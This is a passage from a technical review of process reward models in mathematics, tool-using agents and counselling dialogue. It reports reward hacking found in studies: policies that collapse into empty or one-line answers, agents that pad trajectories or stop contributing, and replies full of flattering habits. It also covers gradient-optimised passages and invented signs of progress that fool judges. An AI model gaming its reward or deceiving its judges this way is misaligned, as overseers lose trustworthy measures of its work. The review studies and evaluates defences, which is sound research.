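$$r_t = \log(1 - h_t),$$

and the rewards add up to the logarithm of the probability that the whole solution succeeds:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t = \log \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - h_t).$$

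CRM can't give a step a score above zero, because a probability can't exceed 1. Suppose a training run adds up the step scores and the model keeps repeating a line. If an ordinary PRM scores that line 0.95, a hundred repetitions add 95 to the total. If CRM gives the same line a 0.95 chance of doing no harm, each repetition lowers the total by 0.05, and a hundred lower it by about 5.

The table shows the average accuracy (%) on six mathematics tests after training with each reward.

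| Reward | Without verifiable rewards | With verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 | – |
| PQM | 36.6 | – |
| PURE | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| CRM | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Verifiable rewards only | – | 43.7 |

CRM, used without any ground-truth answers, did better than verifiable rewards alone. The size of the lead is uncertain because much of it comes from AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems. CRM scored 43.3% there on its own but only 33.3% with verifiable rewards added, which gives an idea of how much scores can vary on such a small test.

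In the main comparison, CRM also differs from the ordinary PRM in two ways at once: how it learns and the sign of its rewards. If the ordinary PRM's scores were positive and the run summed them, training rewarded extra steps, the problem Cheng and colleagues warned about, and taking the logarithm of the scores might have removed much of the repetition without new training.

Capping rewards at zero guards against padding but does not by itself prevent empty answers, because a policy that writes nothing incurs no negative rewards. CRM avoids this problem only if it scores a non-answer as a failure, which it may not do because it was trained on solutions that made a real attempt. Zhang and colleagues saw no collapse into empty answers in their runs.

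Even a PRM that makes no mistakes can give a model an incentive to write more. In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) examined the labels used to train a PRM. The data cover about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions, with each good line labelled +1 and each poor one −1. They added up the labels and the reward for a right answer. If a right answer earns 1, a correct solution with four good lines scores 5, while a wrong one with nine good lines and two poor ones scores 7.

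About 30% of the solutions with the highest total reward for their question had a wrong answer. Some of these may belong to questions that no solution got right. Forbes and colleagues did not train a policy, so the result shows an incentive but not whether a policy would learn to act on it. One of their corrections subtracts a solution's average step reward from each of its step rewards. The step rewards then add up to zero whatever the solution's length, so only the answer affects the total.

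A larger search can reveal a reward model's weaknesses much as training does. In best-of-N selection on MATH500, Zhang and colleagues tested a version of CRM that had learned only whether solutions succeeded, not where they went wrong. Its accuracy fell from 47.0% with 8 candidates to 38.2% with 128, even though the share of problems with at least one correct candidate rose from 73.8% to 90.2%. The larger sets included more correct solutions, but also more wrong ones that the model overrated. The full version of CRM improved from 53.0% to 56.6% over the same range.

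### Text written to raise the score

A direct search for high-scoring text puts more pressure on a PRM than selection does. Tiwari and colleagues added short passages to solutions with faulty reasoning and optimised the passages to raise the score. This attack requires full access to the PRM's weights because it uses gradients, which indicate how each small change in the text would affect the score. The researchers optimised one passage on eight solutions to AIME 2024 problems, then added it to eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems. The table shows the average scores on the AIME 2025 solutions for 100-token passages.

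| PRM | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The attack tripled the scores of the smallest PRM, barely changed those of the larger Skywork model and lowered those of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. A 50-token passage was enough to raise the smallest model's average score to 0.529.

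Random passages of the same length left the small model's scores low, so the choice of words mattered, not the amount of text. The result is therefore not a length bias in the ordinary sense, but it does show that an optimiser can find text the PRM overrates when the addition is long enough.

For the two larger models, a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. On the solutions used for the optimisation, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's average score was 0.658 with no passage and 0.437 with the best 100-token passage, so the search failed to find even a passage that left the score unchanged. A better search might be more successful. Tiwari and colleagues also put the passage at the end of the solution for the Skywork models but before its first line for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, because they use the last step's score for the Skywork models and the lowest step's score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. They suggest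 that using the minimum itself protects Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, since raising one step's score doesn't help if another stays low.

Eight solutions is also a small sample. Without any passage, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM gave one set of eight an average score of 0.658 and the other 0.287, a larger difference than any the attack produced for this model.

### Policies trained on a PRM alone

Tiwari and colleagues also ran ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs the PRM's scores but not its weights. They trained a general-purpose Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME 2024, with the PRM as the only reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero.

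The policy trained on Skywork's scores wrote elaborate solutions with faulty reasoning, while the one trained on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's scores wrote a one-sentence promise to solve the problem step by step, then stopped. Nothing in that sentence is wrong, so the lowest step score is high. Cheng and colleagues saw nearly the same collapse with a different PRM and larger policies, so it is unlikely to be specific to one experiment.

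To find out what the first policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score of the policy's solutions from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. They attribute the lost 43% of the gain to style.

Accuracy on the training problems had hardly moved, so the remaining 57% isn't proof of better reasoning. It may reflect content that the PRM scores highly, such as more advanced-looking methods. Rewording might also slightly lower the score of any text, and the researchers report no comparison with reworded solutions from the untrained policy. In their static tests, however, rewording lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average. The drop of 0.17 is much larger, so training had probably led the policy to wording that this PRM scores highly. The paper doesn't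 report solution lengths before and after training, so it's unknown how much of that was extra length.

The experiment was a severe test because AIME problems are hard for good high-school students and the policy was small. The 2024 exams contain only 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3.3% is one right answer. In most groups every solution must have been wrong, so GRPO could only reinforce differences in the scores that the PRM gave to wrong solutions. Tiwari and colleagues didn't train the same policy on verifiable rewards. Such a run might also have made little progress, but it could not have rewarded a solution for sounding right.

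The same kind of PRM did much less harm as one part of a mixed reward. *Step-GRPO*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, appears to have used the same small Skywork PRM, but combined its scores with rewards for the right answer and the right format in a ratio of 3:4:1. It trained a stronger policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on about 11,000 problems. The trained model's accuracy rose from 28.7% to 36.7% on AIME 2024 and from 84.6% to 88.0% on MATH500.

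Solutions became shorter in this run, partly because the reward was designed to favour fewer steps. The PRM's contribution is roughly the average step score divided by $\ln(n+e)$, where $n$ is the number of steps and $e$ is about 2.72. If every step scores 0.8, a solution of 4 steps gets 0.42 and one of 40 steps gets 0.21. On AIME 2024 the average length fell from 11,815 tokens to 2,779. The two figures may not be comparable, because the first exceeds the 8,000-token limit that Li and colleagues give for their own tests. This run also used a different policy, different problems and a different reward from those of Tiwari and colleagues, so its better result can't be credited to any one of these differences.

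## Biases and attacks found in agent and dialogue settings

Only three of the studies on agents and dialogue used trained PRMs: a benchmark for tool-using agents, an experiment with two cooperating agents, and a brief analysis of household tasks. In most of the others, a general-purpose model was prompted to judge each action. In the main dialogue study, a preference reward model trained on people's choices between whole replies scored every turn. Nearly all the exploits emerged during training without an attacker. Only one study deliberately manipulated a judge, and that judge scored whole trajectories.

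### Judges that credit too many steps

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, collected 1,000 trajectories in which agents looked up facts, called software tools or served customers. Five models attempted each of 200 tasks, and human experts labelled all 8,509 of the agents' steps:

- +1 for a correct step that clearly advances the task;
- 0 for a reasonable step with little effect, such as exploration, an unavoidable error message or a restatement that adds nothing;
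- −1 for a wrong or harmful step, including repeating a failed action without changing strategy.

The neutral label lets an agent explore without a penalty, and a judge that followed these labels perfectly would give no credit for padding a trajectory with extra steps. Two experts labelled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. They could see labels suggested by three language models, which might have influenced them, but a separate group that labelled 100 trajectories without suggestions matched 84.1% of the final labels.

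Fan and colleagues then asked 20 general-purpose models to label the same steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. In 65.8% of trajectories, it correctly located the first error or reported that there was none. The paper analyzes the mistakes of two judges, and both gave +1 too often. They had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labeled correct.

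Overall accuracy hides this bias because most steps are correct. Based on the benchmark's statistics, a judge that always answered +1 would be right on about 63% of steps, and eight of the 20 models did worse. On the BFCL tool-calling tasks, the same strategy would be right about 77% of the time, and at most three models did better.

A judge that labels steps +1 too readily can favour longer trajectories if the total score is the number of positive steps. On GAIA, a set of research questions, failed trajectories average 7.8 steps, of which 2.1 (27%) are correct, while successful ones average 4.0 steps, of which 3.2 (81%) are correct. With perfect labels, the successful trajectories score higher on average. But if a judge also labels half of the remaining steps +1, the failed trajectories score higher, with 5.0 positive steps against 3.6. The share of positive steps still ranks them correctly,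 at 64% for failed trajectories and 90% for successful ones.

Fan and colleagues tried both rules when choosing one of eight attempts at each GAIA task. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Judge | Most positive steps | Highest share of positive steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 41.5 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.7 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 50.9 | 54.7 |
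| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.1 | 54.7 |

The paper calls these models generators, but it gives a single majority-vote result for all of them, so they appear to be judges of the same attempts. The share did better in every row, as the arithmetic of sums and means would suggest. But the percentages fit a test of 53 tasks, so each gap is only two to four tasks.

The share of correct steps also has a length bias, because of the labelling rule. Once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. If two agents both make their first mistake at step 4 and one gives up there, 3 of its 4 steps are correct, or 75%. If the other builds on the mistake for eight more steps, 3 of its 12 steps are correct, or 25%. The agents did equally well before the mistake, so the difference comes entirely from how long they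 continued after it.

This happened with the smallest of the five agents, Qwen3-4B. It completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on hard tasks. Using that share as a training reward could therefore teach an agent to quit after a mistake. The position of the first error doesn't have this flaw, since it is step 4 for both agents in the example.

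### Trained PRMs outside mathematics

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is the main test of trained PRMs on agents. Each of its 984 cases contains the interaction so far, descriptions of the available tools, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one. The researchers got some of the wrong actions by stopping partway through a known correct trajectory and having a model choose the next action. They took others from complete failed attempts, using a language model to find the first mistake and propose a correction. Three models checked the pairs by vote, and people reviewed some of the split decisions.

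The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model preferred the correct action. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PRMs for mathematics or the web** | | | | | |
| Math-Shepherd | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7 | 69.4 | 36.9 | 67.0 | 50.8 |
| Llemma-7B PRM | 41.5 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 60.8 | 52.8 |
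| WebShepherd-8B | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |
| **Trained on tool use** | | | | | |
| ToolPRM-Base | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 55.1 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |
| **General models, prompt only** | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |

On average, the PRMs for mathematics and the web did little better than guessing, so their skill doesn't carry over to tool use. The results in the individual columns are more worrying. A score of 30% on a two-way choice, where guessing would give 50%, suggests that the PRM systematically favored some feature of the wrong actions. That feature may be length, but the paper doesn't break the results down by length. Comparing cases where the correct action is longer with cases where it is shorter would test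 this.

ToolPRM-GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, has the highest average. Its lead over the general models comes entirely from BFCL, one of the two sources of its training data. Without BFCL, it averages 76.0%, against 84.5% for GPT-5 and 84.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The BFCL labels are also somewhat suspect, because both general models scored below 50% on them despite having helped to check them. The three ToolPRMs choose between the two actions after seeing them side by side, so they don't score each step individually.

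When Li and colleagues used the models to select among eight candidates on GTA and BFCL, models that scored below 50% on the benchmark often made the agent's results worse.

The one sign of a position effect comes from *HISR* (2026), which scores segments of a trajectory, each a run of consecutive turns with the same sub-goal. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, its segment-level PRM tended to give later segments more reward. The paper suggests this is because they are closer to completing the task. This pattern would be appropriate for a PRM that estimates the chance of success, at least in trajectories that are going well, but not for one that measures progress.

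### Training on turn scores

The clearest growth in trajectory length was in film editing. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to make parts of film trailers. Depending on the task, the agent chose shots, ordered them, set their start and end points, or added sound and transitions (the "Fine Cut"). Rules, a Gemini model or both scored the finished work, and a different Gemini model scored every turn.

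The researchers trained one agent on the outcome alone and two on the outcome plus the turn scores. The turn scores kept a fixed weight for one of these two agents, while for the other their weight fell to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50. The table shows the results on 81 tasks from films that the agents had not seen.

| | Outcome only | Turn scores, fixed weight | Turn scores, weight reduced to zero |
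|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per attempt | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls per attempt | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Attempts cut off by a budget limit | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Fine Cut score | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Overall score | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |

With the fixed weight, the turn scores kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often ran out of budget before submitting anything. Zhao and colleagues call this reward hacking, and the third run supports their interpretation, since removing the turn scores halfway through prevented most of the damage.

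A likely cause of the growth is that the judge scored inspecting the film above finishing the job. At turn 40, an agent that looked at one more frame would then do better than one that submitted its edit. Simple step inflation can't explain the growth, because the training compared each turn's score with the scores of other attempts at the same turn, so a turn with an average score added no reward. The outcome reward may also have lost its influence on tasks where every attempt ran out of budget, as it does on mathematics problems where every solution is wrong.

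Some of the extra turns were useful. The fixed weight did better than the outcome alone on the Fine Cut, the longest of the four tasks, but worse on the other three. The experiment therefore shows that training on these turn scores produced longer trajectories, but not that the judge scores the same work higher when it takes more turns.

Trajectories can become too long even without a learned scorer. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained chemistry agents with a rule-based reward. In one version, the agent was rewarded for making the required tool calls and was not penalized for others. It learned to make 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed on average. Half of the calls were repeats, and 97% of attempts used up their calls without giving an answer. When the reward also accounted for unnecessary calls, the number of calls fell to within 0.1 of what was needed.

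Two other projects built in safeguards against the same kind of behaviour. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) relies partly on a language model to judge whether an agent followed a good process, such as trying a fix, testing it and trying again. The paper warns that an agent could satisfy this judge by running the same test several times, so it subtracts reward for repeated or empty commands. Like the capped step rewards in mathematics, this component can never be positive. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a reward model that looks up evidence before it gives a verdict. The model searched too much when it was rewarded for using tools even if its verdict was wrong, and too little when only the verdict counted.

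### An agent that contributes nothing

Turn-by-turn training can also lead an agent to contribute nothing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, a system in which one agent plans how to solve a mathematics problem and a second does the reasoning. Both agents are the same language model with different instructions, and their training reward depends only on the final answer. After training, the second agent often left its turn blank or copied the first agent.

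In one problem, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planning agent overlooked the second E and calculated 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoning agent might have caught the mistake, but it wrote nothing in its first turn and then repeated 2,520 as the final answer.

Zhang and colleagues trace this behaviour to a length bias in the training formula, which divides each turn's influence by the number of turns in the dialogue. Suppose two dialogues open the same way and both reach the right answer, one in 2 turns and the other in 6. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short dialogue and 1/6 in the long one, so, other things being equal, training reinforces the choices that led to the short dialogue three times as strongly. Early in training, dialogues with a lazy agent were shorter than the rest. Zhang and colleagues say the formula also favours short dialogues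 when the answer is wrong, but the formula implies the opposite, because dividing by fewer turns also makes a penalty larger.

A PRM could give the second agent credit for its own turns, but when the researchers tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, training collapsed after 30 updates. They attribute the collapse to reward hacking, which is plausible because training with mathematical PRMs has led other policies to write almost nothing. But the paper includes no text from this run and doesn't show the PRM's scores rising as accuracy fell. ReMA also collapsed without a PRM, after about 150 updates with a 7-billion-parameter model and after 20 with a smaller one.

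The printed formula suggests another explanation. It adds the PRM's score to the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities for a turn, rather than to the reward, as one would expect. The training algorithm stops reinforcing a successful turn once this ratio is well above 1, but continues to discourage an unsuccessful one. Adding a high PRM score would therefore prevent the agent from learning from successful turns while still penalizing unsuccessful ones. If the code matches the formula, training could have collapsed without any reward hacking. The experiment shows that this way of using a PRM failed, but it provides little evidence about whether PRMs reward lazy agents.

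### Habits learned in dialogue

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter language model to act as a counsellor. Their reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences between replies. They used MindEval as an independent measure. In MindEval, the counsellor talks to 50 simulated patients and another model rates the conversations from 1 to 6.

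In the main experiment, the policy wrote one reply at a time to conversations from a dataset. The reward model's score rose throughout the 200 updates, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. Ratings of the same conversations by two other judge models showed a similar decline. Most of the decline was in style. The rating for natural, unformulaic language dropped from 3.29 at the peak to an average of 2.52 late in training, while the rating for clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

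The researchers then had the policy write up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the reward was the average of these scores. MindEval rose and then fell again while the reward kept increasing, even though a reward model that sees the whole conversation could detect when every reply opens the same way. The paper plots these curves but doesn't give their values, so the size of the gap is known only for single replies.

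To find out what the policies were exploiting, Baldo and colleagues had another language model, GLM 5.2, read samples of the replies during training and describe bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. In the run with whole conversations it named 13. They include:

- asking two or more questions at once;
- recapping details that the patient has just given;
- wrapping a simple question in several layers of hedging;
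- praising ordinary remarks as "powerful" or "perfect".

By the end of the experiment with single replies, more than 90% of the replies showed at least one of the 20 habits that GLM 5.2 had found there, and the average reply showed more than four. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

Several of these habits add words, and the policy's replies became longer. This is only indirect evidence of a step-length bias, because nobody lengthened a reply and scored it again. GLM 5.2 was also primed to report length inflation and stacked questions, because its instructions listed them as typical tricks. The experiment can't reveal a step-count bias, since the policy had at most four replies and the reward was the average of their scores.

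A judge model also used GLM 5.2's descriptions to check every reply for the habits found so far, and each habit it detected lowered the reward. With these penalties, the policy trained on single replies finished at 3.80 on MindEval instead of 3.37, although its average score from the reward model late in training was lower, at 0.92 instead of 1.00.

Retraining the reward model was less successful. The researchers added about 15,000 pairs in which the better reply had none of the known habits, but the new policy's reward again rose while its MindEval score fell. Most of the habits it learned were new. One was ending a conversation with a bare "Night." or a similar fragment, the opposite of padding. Teaching the reward model to dislike long-winded replies may have made it vulnerable to replies that were too short.

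### Deliberate attacks and missing tests

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests an attack on general-purpose models that judge whole trajectories of web agents. The attack changes only the agent's written reasoning, leaving its actions and the websites' responses unchanged. Across 800 trajectories, it raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Inventing signs of progress worked better than changing the style of the reasoning. Better prompts and more computation for the judge reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. These judges act as outcome reward models, so the result doesn't show how the attack would affect scores for individual steps.

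No one seems to have published a deliberate attack on a trained PRM for agents or dialogue, or a controlled test of its length bias. Several findings from mathematics therefore have no counterpart here:

- Zheng and colleagues' finding in *CoLD* that longer wording raises a step's score;
- the effects of adding recaps or reordering steps in *EST-PRM*;
- the passages that Tiwari and colleagues optimised to raise a PRM's score;
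- the collapse into empty or one-line answers under a PRM's reward alone.

Some of these tests would be easier to run in an agent's environment. In the online shop, a researcher could insert two actions that go back to the list and reopen the page the agent was just reading. This detour would add steps and text without changing the agent's situation, and the researcher could compare the PRM's score for the next action with and without it. The shop would need a generous limit on actions, because under a tight one the detour would lower the agent's actual chance of success. Dialogue is harder to test this way because if a counsellor repeats a question, the patient may answer differently, and that changes the rest of the conversation.

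## Trials of corrections for length and step bias

Few corrections tested on PRMs deal with length directly. CoLD subtracts an estimate of length's effect from each step's score, and one of the defences in *EST-PRM* penalises the number of steps. The other methods are meant to stop PRMs from giving high scores to wrong steps, so any effect on length bias would be a by-product.

### How CoLD corrects a score

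Zheng and colleagues define length bias using a causal graph in which a step's length $L$ and correctness $C$ both affect the PRM's score $P$. Other features $N$, such as fluency, also affect the score, but the researchers consider their influence minor. They aim to remove the effect of length and keep that of correctness.

In principle, this takes a comparison with an impossible step, one of the same length but with its correctness removed. The corrected score is the difference between the two scores:

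$$P(C=c,\,N=n,\,L=\ell) - P(C=c^*,\,N=n^*,\,L=\ell)$$

The stars mark reference values that replace the real ones. No text has these values, so a small language model called the bias estimator approximates the score such a text would get. Its input is a copy of the original text in which random noise shifts each token's number in the model's vocabulary by up to five places. This replaces about nine tokens in ten but keeps the token count the same, so the estimator should learn more from length than from meaning.

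The final formula is

$$r^* = g\,r - c\,g - \alpha\,\ell,$$

where $r$ is the PRM's score, $g$ is the estimator's output on a scale from 0 to 1, $\ell$ is the number of tokens in the step, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The last term is the length penalty. The table applies the formula to two versions of step 2 of the baker solution, with $c = 1.1$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$. The inputs are invented, but the values of $g$ are within the range that Zheng and colleagues print for one problem.

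| | "48 − 3 = 45 rolls are left." | Wordier version |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, $\ell$ | 10 | 40 |
| PRM score, $r$ | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Estimator output, $g$ | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| $g\,r - c\,g$ | −0.034 | −0.036 |
| Length penalty, $\alpha\,\ell$ | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Corrected score, $r^*$ | −0.035 | −0.040 |

The PRM scored the wordier version higher, and the correction reverses the order. An exact correction would have given the two equal scores. All corrected scores are negative because $c$ is greater than any PRM score, but this doesn't matter when the scores are used only to rank solutions.

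In the full method, the PRM and the estimator learn together from three losses. A cross-entropy loss raises the product $g\,r$ for correct steps and lowers it for wrong ones. The other two losses depend on correlations with step length, $\rho_r$ for the PRM's scores and $\rho_b$ for the estimator's outputs:

$$0.1\,\rho_r^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -0.5\,\rho_b^2$$

Minimising these losses makes the PRM's outputs less correlated with step length and the estimator's outputs more correlated with it. Because the correlations are squared, the estimator could minimise its loss equally well by giving lower outputs to longer steps, and the correction would then reward length. The cross-entropy loss probably prevents this if longer steps are more often correct in the training data.

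A developer can also leave an existing PRM unchanged and train only the estimator, which took about three hours on one consumer graphics card.

### Accuracy and length with CoLD

Zheng and colleagues tested CoLD mainly on a PRM they had trained on PRM800K. The PRM chose one of 16 solutions to each problem by comparing their lowest step scores. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, and the average length of the chosen solutions when Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the solutions.

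| Version | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 length | GSM-Plus accuracy | GSM-Plus length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 44.8 | 555.7 | 71.0 | 324.6 |
| Length penalty only | 44.8 | 495.1 | 71.5 | 300.1 |
| Estimator only | 44.8 | 525.0 | 71.5 | 303.6 |
| Estimator and penalty, PRM unchanged | 48.0 | 370.4 | 72.1 | 258.6 |
| Joint training, no penalty | 48.2 | 494.9 | 73.2 | 237.4 |
| Joint training and penalty | 49.2 | 313.2 | 73.8 | 202.5 |

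The full method raised accuracy on MATH500 by 4.4 points, or 22 problems, and cut length by 44%. The penalty alone made the chosen solutions 11% shorter without making them more accurate. (A second table in the paper prints 43.2% for the penalty alone, but the average in the same row fits 44.8%.)

Shorter solutions can't explain the whole gain in accuracy. On MATH500, the solutions selected with joint training alone were almost the same length as those selected with the penalty alone, but accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher with joint training. Joint training also changes the PRM itself, so it may have made the PRM better at finding errors.

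The large cut in length is due in good part to the test's design, in which eight of the 16 candidates were lengthened copies of the other eight. Choosing an original over a copy made by duplication halves the length without changing the answer. CoLD would probably reduce length less with ordinary candidates, which don't come in such pairs.

The comparison with the penalty alone may also understate the penalty's effect. The full formula multiplies the PRM's score by $g$, so if $g$ is about 0.3, the same penalty per token is more than three times as large relative to differences between PRM scores. This could explain why the estimator and the penalty together shortened solutions by much more than the sum of their separate effects. A better comparison would use a penalty three times as strong, without the estimator.

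CoLD improved accuracy much less for the other two policies. On MATH500, accuracy rose by 0.2 points for MetaMath-Mistral-7B and 1.0 for MuggleMath-13B, although the chosen solutions were 32% and 25% shorter. On GSM-Plus, it rose by 1.9 and 1.2 points.

The version that leaves the PRM unchanged gave a similar result on three existing PRMs: Math-Shepherd, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and the implicit PRM EurusPRM. Each was tested with three policies on two datasets, for a total of 18 comparisons. The chosen solutions became shorter in all 18, but accuracy rose in 12, fell in 5 and stayed the same in 1. Only four gains exceeded one point, and three of those were for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on MATH500.

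Zheng and colleagues also tried four corrections designed for ordinary reward models. On Llama-3-70B's solutions to MATH500, the correction from *Loose lips sink ships* raised accuracy by one point, while the other three lowered it by 1.8 to 5.8 points and selected longer solutions than the uncorrected PRM. CoLD did better with two newer and stronger policies, raising MATH500 accuracy from 85.2% to 90.4% with Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% with DeepSeek-V3.1, with solutions about 30% shorter.

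### Does the estimator remove only length?

The direct evidence that the estimator responds to length is limited to two printed examples, which don't show how it behaves across thousands of ordinary steps. In one, it gives similar outputs for a correct step and an incorrect step of similar length. In the other, its attention pattern, which shows how strongly it connects the tokens, is nearly the same for two sentences of equal length but different meaning.

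Without the noise, accuracy fell from 49.2% to 47.2% on MATH500 and from 73.8% to 71.4% on GSM-Plus. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an estimator trained on clean text also picks up meaning, and they acknowledge that some meaning may still get through the noise. Stronger noise made little difference. Digits are one possible leak. Many vocabularies list the ten digits side by side, so a small shift often turns a digit into another digit or a nearby symbol, and the estimator could still recognise a calculation.

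The formula itself also does more than remove length. It can be rewritten as

$$r^* = -g\,(c - r) - \alpha\,\ell.$$

The estimator's output therefore has a larger effect the further the PRM's score is below $c$. With $c = 1.1$, raising $g$ from 0.26 to 0.33 lowers the corrected score by 0.009 if the PRM gives the step 0.97, by 0.042 if it gives 0.50 and by 0.074 if it gives 0.05. Long steps with low PRM scores thus lose much more than long steps with high scores, and the low-scoring steps may include correct but difficult calculations.

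With a lower $c$, the effect can change sign. For MetaMath-Mistral's solutions, the best of the five values of $c$ tried was 0.7, and at that value a larger $g$ *raises* the score of every step that the PRM scores above 0.7. If $g$ increases with length, the estimator then rewards these steps for being long, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it subtracts a length bias.

The correlation losses also penalise a perfect PRM if longer steps are more often correct. In the earlier example, 60% of short steps and 80% of long ones are correct. With equal numbers of each, the correlation is 0.22 and the loss is 0.1 × 0.22², or about 0.005, which pushes the PRM slightly away from correct scores.

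Removing a correlation across a dataset also doesn't guarantee that a bias disappears when a model compares solutions to the same problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports a correction for ordinary reward models that reduced the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on a set of chat prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the correlation was negative and stronger than before for three of four models. On GSM8K, it was positive and stronger than before for all four. The distinction applies to CoLD because its losses use the correlation across a training batch, while best-of-N compares solutions to one problem.

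CoLD penalizes every token equally, whether it belongs to a calculation or to padding, and makes no exception for steps that need to be long. Each solution is judged by its lowest step score, so one long step can get it rejected. The table shows how Llama-3-70B's solutions on MATH500 were affected when Zheng and colleagues changed the strength of the penalty.

| $\alpha$ | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
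| 0.00001 | 47.9 | 350.6 |
| 0.0001 | 49.2 | 313.2 |
| 0.001 | 48.6 | 253.5 |
| 0.01 | 42.4 | 223.5 |
| 0.1 | 38.8 | 222.6 |

The strongest setting subtracts a full point for every ten tokens, which is more than the whole range of the PRM's scores, so the rule in effect picks the solution whose longest step is shortest. Its accuracy is six points below the uncorrected PRM's. Some long steps are evidently worth keeping, and a mild penalty has little effect on most of them. The main results use the best of these settings, apparently chosen on the same test problems, so they may be slightly inflated.

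On ProcessBench, the PRM trained with CoLD reached an F1 of 60.9, compared with 56.5 for another PRM trained on PRM800K, and its lead was larger on the hardest problems. So the training doesn't seem to damage error detection. But the usual threshold of 0.5 can't apply to corrected scores that are all negative, and the paper doesn't state whether the test included the subtraction.

After the correction, the plotted scores of original and lengthened steps look much more alike. A stricter test, in line with the target in *One Bias After Another*, would pair long correct steps with short wrong ones, and short correct steps with long wrong ones, then count how often the corrected score is higher for the correct step.

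### Flagging padded and reordered solutions

Shihab and colleagues tried to detect manipulated solutions instead of repairing their scores. They tested three defences on Math-Shepherd, using 1,000 unedited solutions to set the thresholds:

- Pairing the PRM with a language-model critic and using the lower of their two scores.
- Abstaining when the PRM's score is unusual compared with the scores of unedited solutions.
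- Subtracting 0.02 from the score for every step.

The table shows how often each defence flagged edited solutions. The last column gives the AUROC, the probability that the defence rates a randomly chosen edited solution as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unedited one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

| Defence | Recaps flagged | Reordered solutions flagged | False alarms | AUROC |
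|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM and critic | 19% | 34% | 5–6% | 0.72 |
| Statistical abstention | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Step penalty | 13% | 22% | 4–5% | 0.63 |

Even the best detector, the critic method, misses most edited solutions. If 100 of 1,000 solutions contained added recaps, it would flag 19 of them, along with about 45 of the 900 unedited ones.

The critic may also contribute little to detection. The rule flags an edited solution if the lower of the two scores is more than 10% above the PRM's score for the original. If the critic gives the solution 0 instead of 1, the lower score is 0 and the rule can't flag it. The critic can therefore only remove flags from solutions it considers wrong. Using the lower score to *rank* solutions makes more sense, since a padded wrong solution that the critic rejects would drop to the bottom. Shihab and colleagues don't report how this would affect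 best-of-N accuracy.

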